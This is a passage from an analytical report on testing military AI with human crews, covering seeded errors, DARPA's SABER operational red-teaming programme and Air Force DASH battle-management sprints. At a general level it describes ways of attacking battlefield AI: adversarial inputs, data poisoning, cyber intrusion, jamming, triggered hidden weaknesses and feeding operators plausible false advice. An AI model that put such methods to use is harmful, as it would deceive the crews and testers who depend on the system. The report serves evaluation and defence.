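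Regular training could include wrong labels at much lower rates. If crews already spend an hour a week in a simulator, instructors can insert a wrong label every few weeks and record what happens over six months, which is too long for crews to stay suspicious. But the software may change during that time, and combined results from two versions are not a valid test of either.

All of these depend on what the crews know. Testers can honestly say that the software is sometimes wrong, as it will be in service, without saying how often it will be wrong in the exercise. Crews talk to each other, so later crews need different tracks. Afterwards testers should identify the seeded errors and give the software's real record, or crews will return to base with a distrust that may not be justified there. On balance, the rare first errors are better evidence for a pass than heavy seeding, which is more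 useful for finding out why crews fail.

### Recording, debriefing and retesting

For every track, the log must record the object's true identity, the label and confidence shown on the screen, and the time of each crew action. Porter and colleagues recommend building recorders into AI systems from the start, so that exercises and real missions both produce usable data. They also want testers to have rights to that data and to the software's decision process, because companies' trade-secret claims have already kept testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems work. With access to the software's internal state, testers can tell whether a wrong label came from a dirty sensor, a coding error or too little training data.

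The debrief should begin before the crew learn the answers. Once an operator knows that an object labelled "gull" was a drone, she may sincerely remember suspecting it even if she didn't. Testers can ask what she thought the object was and why, play back the recording, and only then tell her what it was. They might learn that she rejected a wrong label by luck, or that she saw the error and assumed her partner was dealing with it.

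After a fix, testers repeat the conditions that crews passed as well as those they failed, because an update that improves labels in rain can make them worse at night. The Department of Defense recommends adding known failure cases to the tests that developers repeat after each code change. Developers may have tuned the software to those cases, so testers also need new tracks, along with some new crews. If six of the original crews return alongside six new ones and score much higher, that would suggest that the returning crews had learned the exercise and the equipment had improved less than it seemed.

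### Simulator, live range or both

Testers distinguish an exercise's live, virtual and constructive elements. Live elements are real people and equipment in a real place. Virtual elements are simulations that people operate, such as a console fed with artificial radar tracks. Constructive elements are modelled entirely in software, such as a simulated swarm of computer-controlled drones.

| | Simulation | Live range | Mixture |
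|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Only as good as the models of sensors, weather and opponent | Real sensors and weather, with friendly staff playing the enemy | Real consoles and radar, with artificial drones added |
| Repeatability | Every crew can face the same track | Wind, light and flying vary between runs | Artificial tracks repeat exactly and live ones don't |
| Cost | High to build, low for each extra run | High for every run | Fewer flights, but specialists must link the parts |
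| Safety | A crew can shoot down an airliner harmlessly | Limits on jamming, firing and nearby aircraft | Dangerous events stay artificial |

The Department of Defense regards simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. Testers then alternate between methods that cover many cases and smaller, more accurate tests that check the results.

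Computers can run the software-only arm faster than real time, but crews have to work in real time. If each track takes three minutes including preparation, a crew needs four hours for its 80 tracks with the software and another four hours without it. That is manageable in a simulator. Flying all 1,920 tracks on a range, and waiting for the right weather, would take far longer.

A workable plan for the airfield would put all 12 crews through the simulator, then test three of them on a range in the easiest and hardest conditions. With 10 tracks per crew in each condition, that makes 60 live tracks. If crews override 80 per cent of wrong labels in the simulator but 40 per cent on the range, the simulator results shouldn't count towards a pass until someone has explained the difference. At a seeding rate of 20 per cent, only 12 of the 60 tracks would have wrong labels, so the comparison would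 reveal a large gap but could easily miss a small one.

A live range has artificial features too. Because some labels are deliberately wrong, testers have to disable the gun or make sure it can't hit anything that matters, and the crew will know they have done so. Real drones don't guarantee a realistic enemy either. The autonomous-systems guidebook points out that adversaries conceal their capabilities and tactics, so testers have to guess at some of these, both on the range and in the simulator.

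Porter and colleagues suggest a gradual approach, modelled on the training of junior doctors, for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. The military first deploys the least risky function, under supervision, and records what the system would have done with the riskier ones. At the airfield, the software could label objects for several months while the gun stayed under separate human control. Testers would check what the object turned out to be each time the software would have fired. They would learn the software's true error rate in real weather, and whether the 1 per cent figure was ever right. They would still need the exercise to learn how the crew behave when the gun acts on a wrong label.

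## What does an operational red team do?

An operational red team tries to make the mission fail, for example by getting a drone through to the parked aircraft. The airfield exercise relies mostly on scripted decoys and wrong labels, but a red team chooses for itself which parts of the counter-drone post to attack and looks for whatever the testers have missed.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to the war games of the early 19th-century Prussian army, which used blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to attack classified computer systems. Since 2022 the term has also covered people who type provocative questions into a chatbot, so a buyer can no longer learn much from the statement that a system "has been red-teamed".

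### Laboratory tests, chatbots and missions

An operational red team examines the mission, whereas laboratory robustness tests and prompt-based red-teaming examine the model. In a robustness test, researchers alter a model's inputs and count how often its answer changes. In prompt-based red-teaming, people talk to a language model to draw out wrong or harmful replies.

| | Laboratory robustness test | Prompt-based red-teaming | Operational red team |
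|---|---|---|---|
| What the team attacks | The model's inputs or training data | The model, through conversation | Surroundings, sensors, data links, software and crew |
| What it knows beforehand | Often everything about the model | What an ordinary user sees, sometimes more | What a plausible opponent could learn |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A wrong or harmful reply | A failed mission |
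| Who operates the system | Nobody | The testers | The crew who will use it in service |

A wrong label doesn't always make the mission fail. The airfield software might misread a drone for half a second and then correct itself, or the crew might notice from the radar that the label makes no sense. The mission can also fail with a correct label if the label reaches the screen after the drone has arrived.

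Laboratory results are a poor guide to which attacks would work in the field. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that researchers had concentrated on attacks that require unimpeded access to a model, which an opponent is unlikely to have. Researchers had also measured these attacks on standard data sets that do not resemble operations. But the committee warned that an attacker can sometimes develop an attack on a similar, more accessible model and then use it on the protected one. A successful laboratory attack is therefore a reason to test the system in the field, even if the model is kept secret.

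### SABER: the gap and the systems under test

DARPA is trying to build a model operational red team for AI through a two-year programme named SABER. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can achieve. SABER is meant to show how close an opponent could get to that limit in bad light, with moving vehicles and no inside help.

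In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, programme manager Bastian (2025) wrote that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist." Military cybersecurity testers have an established sequence that ends with a full adversarial assessment, but for AI he found only early steps, such as looking for weaknesses in isolation. He wrote that AI red-teaming lacked tools, tactics, a test ground and guidelines for certifying the red teams. Since 2024, the Pentagon's testing manual had required testers to examine deliberate deception of AI systems, so on Bastian's account the requirement came before the means to meet it.

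According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, the programme covers two kinds of vehicle that DARPA thought the military could deploy within one to three years. In the first exercise, an uncrewed ground vehicle crosses rough terrain to a goal, probably using cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, laser ranging and radar. The red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, small helicopter-type drones with fewer sensors carry out reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make more of the missions fail.

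The software on both is discriminative AI, which interprets data, for example by deciding whether an object is a rock or a bush. DARPA excludes generative AI. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was already red-teaming language models but was not focusing on classic machine learning in battlefield systems. This division of effort is sensible for a small programme. The programme would cover software like the airfield's drone classifier, but a language model that advises a commander would still need testing with the commander's staff.

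### Techniques and levels of access

The programme combines four classes of technique under the acronym PACE:

- physical changes to the surroundings that the sensors observe
- adversarial AI, meaning inputs or training data shaped to exploit how a model learns and decides
- cyber intrusion into the computers and networks that store, train or run the model
- electronic warfare, the use of radio and other energy to interfere with sensors.

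Earlier research mostly studied these techniques one at a time. SABER's team is supposed to link them into a sequence, so that one technique provides the access or information that another needs. This is closer to what a capable opponent would do, and it can reveal a weakness that specialists working separately would each consider minor.

A red team's attack must work through the AI. Breaking into a computer to corrupt the model's view of the road is within scope, but taking over the steering directly is not. This restriction keeps the results from duplicating ordinary cyber tests. Certification, however, would require testing both kinds of attack on the same mission, because an opponent could exploit either weakness, regardless of which office tests for it. The National Academies committee thought that ordinary software and network weaknesses would often pose a greater risk than attacks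 specific to AI.

DARPA's solicitation does not promise the team passwords, planted weaknesses or copies of the model before an exercise. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's answers to bidders, adds that the team will get general information about the system and that experiments will compare four levels of access. DARPA names these levels but does not define them, so the descriptions below follow common usage.

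| Level | What the team can typically use | What a successful attack suggests |
|---|---|---|
| White box | The model's full internal details | The weakness exists, but an opponent may need stolen information |
| Grey box | Some details, such as the type of model | Partial leaks could be enough |
| Black box | Only the system's responses to inputs | An opponent who can probe the system could find the weakness |
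| Hidden box | Little or no direct contact with the model | Keeping the model secret gives little protection |

Running the same mission with red teams that know different amounts about the model helps defenders decide what to protect. If attacks succeed with full details and fail without them, guarding the model's files is valuable. If attacks succeed in every case, the developers have to change the model, the sensors or the way the unit uses them.

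### The cycle of exercises and the score

Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the team uses existing tools to set a baseline. Contractors then supply new techniques, one contractor combines them into a common toolkit, and the team tries again. A government group directs the attacks and also designs and evaluates the exercises. This is convenient for research, but in a certification test the attackers should not evaluate their own work.

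DARPA scores the team by how much damage it does, how quickly and at what cost:

effectiveness = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights, which add up to 1, reflect how much each factor matters in that mission. DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10 per cent in month three, 20 per cent in month six and 40 per cent in month nine.

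In a hypothetical example, a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour when nobody attacks it. Damage has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost each have a weight of 0.25.

| | Baseline | Faster and cheaper attack | More damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed under attack | 12 km/h | 12 km/h | 6.3 km/h |
| P | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| T and C (each) | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Effectiveness | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

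Both improved attacks meet the 40 per cent target, although one slows the vehicle no more than the baseline did. That is reasonable for DARPA, since more opponents can afford a cheap attack. But the commander of a supply convoy needs to know whether the vehicle will average 12 or 6 kilometres an hour, and the combined score does not show this. Bastian's slides also describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for operational security risk. The inverse falls as attacks become quicker, cheaper and more damaging, so a lower value would mean greater risk for the vehicle's owner.

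### Awards, and no public results

Several contractors have announced or received SABER work. BAE Systems' contract is worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). A contract notice on BidPulsar lists about $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical-world techniques and take part in field tests.

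DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but HigherGov, a contracts database, lists Lockheed Martin's contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the programme's first month was February 2026, the ground exercise would take place between June 2026 and February 2027 under the solicitation's timetable, and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. No results appear to be public yet, so SABER offers a detailed design for an operational red team but no public evidence of how well military systems withstand one.

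### The operator as part of the target

An opponent who can't fool the software may still defeat the crew. The opponent can overload them with more alerts than they can check before the decision window closes, or distract them when an important label appears. The opponent can also exploit plausible false advice, a wrong output that the crew don't question because it fits what they already expect. In the experiments described earlier, people often deferred to a machine that disagreed with them, which suggests that false advice could work even when the crew have time to think.

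A red team that measures only software errors can therefore rank its own techniques in the wrong order. Suppose it tries two on the airfield software, with 100 tracks each:

| | Obvious errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels produced | 40 | 15 |
| Wrong labels the crew correct | 32 | 3 |
| Wrong labels the crew act on | 8 | 12 |

In a purely technical test, the first technique would appear more dangerous because it fools the software more than twice as often. But the second does more harm when the crew is at their consoles. Retraining the model might remove most of the obvious errors, while the plausible ones might require an independent sensor or more time for the crew to decide.

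Many technical red teams leave operators out for practical reasons. A computer can run thousands of altered images through a model overnight, but trained crews are scarce, get tired and learn from each attempt. When a crew fails, testers also have to work out whether the attack, the display or the training was responsible. Another obstacle is that red-teamers often lack training outside their technical field, according to Majumdar and colleagues, who want teams to study how users come to over-rely on a system. The National Academies' Air Force committee found, in the summary of *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), that existing approaches to designing trustworthy AI did not consider the people who interact with it, and that researchers did not yet understand well how attacks affect humans and AI working together.

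SABER only partly fills this gap. DARPA told bidders that it would judge the red team partly by its effect on the decisions of a "human on-the-loop", someone who supervises the system and can step in. But the published measures are vehicle speed and mission success, with no separate count of the supervisor's mistakes. DARPA also ruled out cyber attacks on the defenders' command-and-control nodes, although an opponent might well attack the operators through them.

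One bidder's question identified the ground vehicles as part of RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road autonomy, and DARPA answered without correcting the name. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a separate demonstration at Fort Knox in which four RACER vehicles drove themselves and detected simulated targets, while a human approved each engagement. An attack that left the vehicles' speed unchanged but sent the human a convincing false target would barely affect a speed measure.

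### When findings lead to no repair

The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force and Space Force set up an activity devoted to red-teaming AI-based systems, test systems against the threats it uncovers, and direct investment towards its findings. Once the red team discovers a new way to make a system fail, the regular testers then check for it in every system that might share the weakness. Without this second step, each programme would have to rediscover the problem.

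Majumdar and colleagues criticise red-teaming without follow-up. Organisations should record each problem, rank it by risk, reduce it and check that the fix has not created another. If they do none of this, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Patriot's history supports this criticism, because operational tests had exposed its misclassifications but had not led to a full fix.

SABER is open to the same criticism, at least on paper. DARPA told bidders that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities, not in defence, and that making the tested systems more robust was out of scope, though it promised to share feedback with the defenders. A supporter could reply that the military needs competent attackers before it can repair anything, and that a programme with a limited budget should do one job well. That is a fair argument for a research programme, but a certification scheme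 that copied SABER would also need someone with the duty and the money to make repairs.

Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. Some repairs cost more than they save, and the National Academies committee noted that making a model more robust against attack often seems to reduce its ordinary performance. Commanders can also respond without changing the software. If the red team can deceive the airfield camera only at dusk, commanders could require a second sensor then or exclude dusk from the operating envelope.

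These replies justify leaving a weakness in place only after somebody has weighed it. A workable rule would give every serious finding a named owner, a recorded decision and, where there is a fix, a date for attacking the system again. The owner must have authority over the part that failed. The Army's evaluator had no such authority over Patriot training. Some critics would go further and let the red team block fielding.

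The red team's second attack should differ from its first. The National Academies committee found that the defences developers design against known attacks do not work against new ones. If the airfield software now recognises the exact decoy that fooled it last month, the red team should try a different decoy of the same general kind before anyone calls the weakness repaired.

### Secrecy, skill and an opponent who adapts

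A full account of a successful attack would help an opponent repeat it. Participants in SABER's exercises need at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. Another reason for secrecy, according to the National Academies committee, is that opponents' AI may have the same weaknesses. But a crew without clearance may never learn what fooled the last crew, and outsiders can't judge whether a pass was hard to earn. Officials could reduce these problems by releasing the date, software version, number of crews, level of access and number of failed missions, while withholding the methods. They could also teach crews the warning signs of an attack without explaining how to carry it out.

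The result depends heavily on the red team's skill. Suppose a system has five serious weaknesses and a team has a 30 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. There is about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that the team finds none and the system appears sound. For a team with a 60 per cent chance of finding each weakness, that falls to about 1 per cent. SABER's own targets assume that the red team will improve considerably within nine months, so an unchanged vehicle that withstood the attacks in month one might fail in month nine.

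No guidelines exist for certifying AI red teams, so testers need another way to check a team's skill. One option is to plant a few known weaknesses in a test copy of the system and count how many the team finds. This applies the seeded-error method to the red team and has a similar drawback, because planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

Even a skilled red team uses the attack methods known at the time. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) promises exercises that are "more than just one-off verifications", and SABER's toolkit is supposed to incorporate new techniques as they appear. An opponent can also study a system after it enters service and prepare for the version the testers approved. Some hidden weaknesses remain inactive until an attacker supplies a particular trigger, and the National Academies committee considered testing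 every trigger impossible in practice. The committee recommended separate software to detect drops in performance. Testers can check that software by deliberately causing a failure.

The committee also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions that a force keeps hidden until a war so that opponents can't study them. This would make an attack harder to prepare but create a problem for certification. The reserve model would make different mistakes from the one the crew know, and the crew would first see those mistakes in combat unless they had also trained and been tested with it in secret.

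## What have military exercises found so far?

No results from SABER appear to be public, but the US Air Force has released figures from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these experiments, serving personnel planned missions with and without AI decision-support software. Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks.

In each two-week sprint, several teams of programmers build tools for one kind of decision, and battle managers try them in simulated missions at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The participants do this work for a living, so the sprints avoid one weakness of the laboratory studies, most of which relied on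 students or members of the public.

### DASH 1: what to do about a contact

In an April 2025 exercise, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions, from attack to rescue and resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable in response to whatever appeared in the scenario. Four company teams and one military team wrote new software for the task. According to the official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first worked with only their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software.

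Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge, said average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

Only the decision time describes people and software working together. The other results describe the software's output, so they don't show whether battle managers removed its errors or added their own. Practice may explain part of the improvement in decision time, because the unaided run came first. It probably can't explain all of a seven-fold change, but the result is hard to assess because the release gives neither the actual times nor the number of battle managers.

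### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

In July 2025, six company teams and one military team built tools that chose the best available weapon system for an identified target. The programmers watched battle managers work unaided, then revised their tools as the battle managers used them. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

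Officials gave different figures for how much faster the software was. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the Air Force team, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster.

| Basis of comparison | People | Software | Difference |
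|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a set of options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 times |
| Time per option | 5.3 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 400 times |
| Ohlund's figure | Not given | Not given | 16 times |

A reporter calculated the 400-fold figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Ohlund did not explain the basis for his much lower figure, which doesn't follow from Claude's numbers.

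None of these figures measures how long a person needs to check the results. At two minutes each, a battle manager would need 20 minutes to check all ten options, longer than the people took to devise three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, too many for anyone to read. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager would probably look at the first few. The Air Force has not published how often those were valid.

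Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude gave TWZ the example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud over the target. TWZ called such mistakes hallucinations in its headline, but Claude did not. His example is an omission, which programmers could correct by making the tool factor in the weather. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks.

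The official account nevertheless said the software was as accurate as people, which is consistent with Claude's description if people also produced many unworkable plans. It also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. A single, seemingly easy correction would have raised that above 90 per cent, but the battle managers in the sprint used the tool without it.

A battle manager might miss the cloud problem because the plan contains a suitable aircraft, weapon and target and looks correct on screen. Errors about unfamiliar equipment could be even harder to catch. The scenarios included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and space systems, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He welcomed software that suggested options he wouldn't have thought of. But he is least able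 to check those suggestions, even though they may be the most useful to him.

### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

The sprint of September 2025 dealt with whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber strike, for example, might include the route, refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences. Seven teams built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The official release, Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

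| | Time | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best software tool | Under 1 minute | 97% |
| People with software | Not published | Not published |

The last row matters most for a human-machine team. An operator could in principle raise the 97 per cent to 100 by rejecting the few bad plans, or lower it by changing good ones.

The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, luck would raise the highest score to about 93 per cent on average. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it is a reason to want the other tools' scores, which the Air Force has not released.

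Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, an hour to solve them and pressure to decide at once. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted its data and reworked the written guidance so that the software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

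These conditions make 48 per cent a poor estimate of how battle managers perform in their normal jobs. They also raise doubts about human review, because someone who can't remember a missile's performance when writing a plan may not notice the wrong missile in the software's plan. Checking a plan may still be easier than writing one, especially if the operator has time to look up the figures. DASH 3 could have tested this by asking the same people to judge a mixture of good and bad plans.

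Ohlund reported that his team observed no hallucinations, but even the best tool produced some invalid plans. The release describes hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", which would include some of the invalid plans. Ohlund may have meant only that the tools did not invent facts, such as an aircraft that did not exist in the scenario.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said her trust grew because some of the plans were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. That trust would be appropriate if she was still finding the faulty parts, but the release doesn't report how many faults the participants found.

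### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three decisions in a larger experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool proposed actions, another matched weapons or other equipment to them, and a third built the full plan, so each simulation could combine tools from different companies. Space Force members joined the Air Force crews.

Joining tools in this way can compound their errors. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, make independent mistakes and never correct one another, the final plan is right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). An operator who sees only the final plan may also struggle to tell which tool went wrong. MASH was an opportunity to measure these errors, but the Air Force has published neither an error rate nor the share of plans that were viable. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis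 was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

The main public figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. During that week the team had practised, and programmers sitting behind the operators had changed the tools in response to their comments. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the volume and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week. Changing the tools during an exercise is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the tools and how much from practice.

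During MASH, the Air Force called operators "expert evaluators" and asked them to stress-test the tools' decision logic and identify limitations. This can uncover faults, but it doesn't show how many a busy crew would notice.

In another DASH sprint in July 2026, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenarios, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This could be a good test of whether crews check their software. If the new rules forbid strikes near a port and the tool still recommends one, the crew have to notice that a previously valid plan is now unlawful. The Air Force Research Laboratory's software assessed runs with and without the new tools in real time, but the release gives no figures for speed, valid plans or missed errors.

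### A Patriot test with a bad result

The Army's 2006 test of revised Patriot software came closer than DASH to examining whether crews catch machine errors. Hawley reported frequent simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, which directly measure the combined failure of crew and software. None of the published DASH figures measures this. The Patriot test also preceded a real decision about whether to release the software.

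TWZ reports that in DARPA's earlier cockpit tests, a pilot switched off his AI assistant, convinced that it would endanger him. TWZ does not report whether he was right, and a single case does not show how often pilots reject such assistants.

### How demanding were the tests?

The table compares the conditions described in public accounts. "Not reported" means an account does not mention the condition, so it may have been present.

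| Event | Sensor data degraded? | Adversary attacked the software? | Time limited? | Who scored the results? | Could a poor result have stopped fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Time pressure, but no limit reported | Air Force assessment team | No, the tools were prototypes |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 45-minute runs | Air Force, with its 711th Human Performance Wing collecting data | No, the tools were prototypes |
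| DASH 3, September 2025 | Not reported; staff announced weather effects | Not reported | One hour | Air Force | No, the tools were prototypes |
| MASH, May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Air Force, with comments from operators | Not reported |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Time pressure, but no limit reported | Air Force Research Laboratory | Not reported |
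| Patriot software test, 2006 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Army | It should have informed the release decision |

Because of limits in the simulation, DASH 3 staff introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The crews had to change their plan, but they knew about the closure, so this was not degraded input, such as a faint radar track or an out-of-date report that the software might misread. DASH 2 had some unplanned data problems. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message.

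DASH 2 set a red side against a blue side, and the tools helped blue choose weapons to use against red. An enemy in the scenario is different from an attack on the software, however, and none of the accounts describes anyone feeding the tools false tracks or altering their data.

The Air Force both organised and scored the DASH sprints. Using its own experts as judges made sense because they know whether a strike plan would work. But it is unclear from the accounts whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Hiding this from them would have been an easy way to guard against bias for or against the software.

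### Speed and the missing count of errors

The five Air Force events, which make up most of this record, mainly show how quickly software can produce plans and how many it can produce. Only the Patriot test has a published result on whether crews avoided acting on wrong classifications, and that result does not include a numerical rate. Counting events exaggerates this imbalance, because all five Air Force events belong to one series. Other programmes, such as the Air Force's X-62A air-combat trials and the Army's Scarlet Dragon targeting exercises, may have had different aims.

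The Air Force's timings for DASH 2 and DASH 3 measure how long the software took to make a recommendation. They do not cover the decision window, which opens when the recommendation appears. The effect of faster software on safety depends on whether commanders use the time saved to give crews longer to check a plan or to demand decisions sooner.

The Air Force could have measured how often crews caught the tools' mistakes in DASH 2 with little extra work, because the tools were already making them. If a tool is right 70 per cent of the time and makes one recommendation for each of 20 problems, a crew would see about six bad recommendations without testers planting any. Testers would only need to record which of these the crew accepted and how long it took to reject the others. The 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, so the Air Force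 may already have some of these numbers.

Measuring speed first is reasonable for an early experiment, since there is little point in studying how people supervise a tool that doesn't save them time. But the crew's ability to catch errors will matter more if the division of work changes as Ohlund expects. He told SIGNAL Media, for *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that a human in the loop helps to create the decision, while a human "on the loop" makes the final choices from recommendations the computer has already sorted and prioritised. That person has done less of the work that would reveal a mistake.

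The purpose of the sprints is changing too. Claude said in 2025 that a real system would need more than two weeks of programming. In the account of the July 2026 sprint, Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth said the framework would ensure that "once a capability is validated here", the Air Force could move it to classified networks for operational use. If "validated" means that the software connects properly and saves time, the published evidence partly supports it, but that evidence does not support a claim that crews can use the software safely when its recommendations are wrong.

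Classified results may differ from the public ones in either direction. The DASH sprints used unclassified approximations of military data, and battle managers might do much better than 48 per cent on the networks and weapons data they know. Software that a company had prepared for the unclassified data might do worse on the real data, or better because the real data are more complete. The armed forces may also have run secret tests with jamming and deception that would fill gaps in the public results.

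## How much can a passed exercise prove?

If the armed forces ran the exercise that is missing from the public record and no airfield crew shot at a friendly aircraft, the strength of that evidence would depend first on how many friendly aircraft the crews saw. A crew and software that shoot at one friendly aircraft in ten still have a 35 per cent chance of letting ten in a row pass.

### Trials without a failure

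In this example, each friendly aircraft or drone that approaches is a trial, and shooting at it is a failure. If the team fails at a rate of *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a team with a failure rate of *p* or higher would rarely pass by luck. Solving for *n* gives the number of trials they need:

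n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| What testers want to show | Failures allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 0 | 29 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 0 | 299 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 1 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 1% in each of eight conditions | 0 | 2,392 |

Testers call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a team with a failure rate of 1 per cent would pass the 299-trial test only about 5 per cent of the time. A pass doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the team's failure rate is below 1 per cent, because that probability also depends on how good the team was likely to be before the test.

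The airfield exercise had eight conditions, with 120 decisions in each. If half the objects were friendly and the crews shot at none of them, testers could rule out only failure rates above about 4.9 per cent in each condition. Even a 1 per cent failure rate would be a lenient standard for this mistake. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, about 0.005 per cent of coalition flights. Showing a rate below that would take about 60,000 trials without a failure. Testers can use fewer trials if they choose hard cases, but then they measure the failure rate only on hard cases and must separately estimate how often such cases occur.

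The same arithmetic applies to catching wrong labels. The exercise had 24 wrong labels per condition and a pass mark of 80 per cent. Crews that caught 20 of the 24 would pass with 83 per cent, but their true catch rate could be as low as 66 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their true rate was at least 80 per cent, they could miss only one.

A test that allows no failures also rejects good teams. A team with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent standard, has a 74 per cent chance of passing 299 trials in one condition and a 9 per cent chance of passing in all eight. Allowing one failure in 473 trials raises the chance of passing a single condition to 92 per cent, which is probably worth the extra 174 trials.

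### Many decisions, few crews

These figures assume that every trial is independent, but ten decisions by one crew are not as informative as one decision by each of ten crews. If a crew misunderstands the radar display, it may make the same mistake all day. Testers can correct for this approximately by multiplying the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)r

Here *m* is the number of trials per crew, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same crew. An *r* of 0 means one decision doesn't help predict the crew's next, and an *r* of 1 means each crew either always fails or never does. With ten trials per crew and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the 299 trials become about 568, which would take 57 crews.

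Running more trials with the same crews soon adds little information. If the correlation between trials by the same crew is 0.1, 12 crews can never provide more information than 120 independent trials (12 divided by 0.1), however many they run. They therefore can't show a failure rate below 1 per cent on their own. Money may be better spent on bringing in more crews than on running more tracks through the simulator.

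### Problems that more trials cannot solve

Crews expect trouble during a test. A thousand more trials would measure more precisely how they behave when they are suspicious, but would not show how the same people behave in their sixth quiet month at the base.

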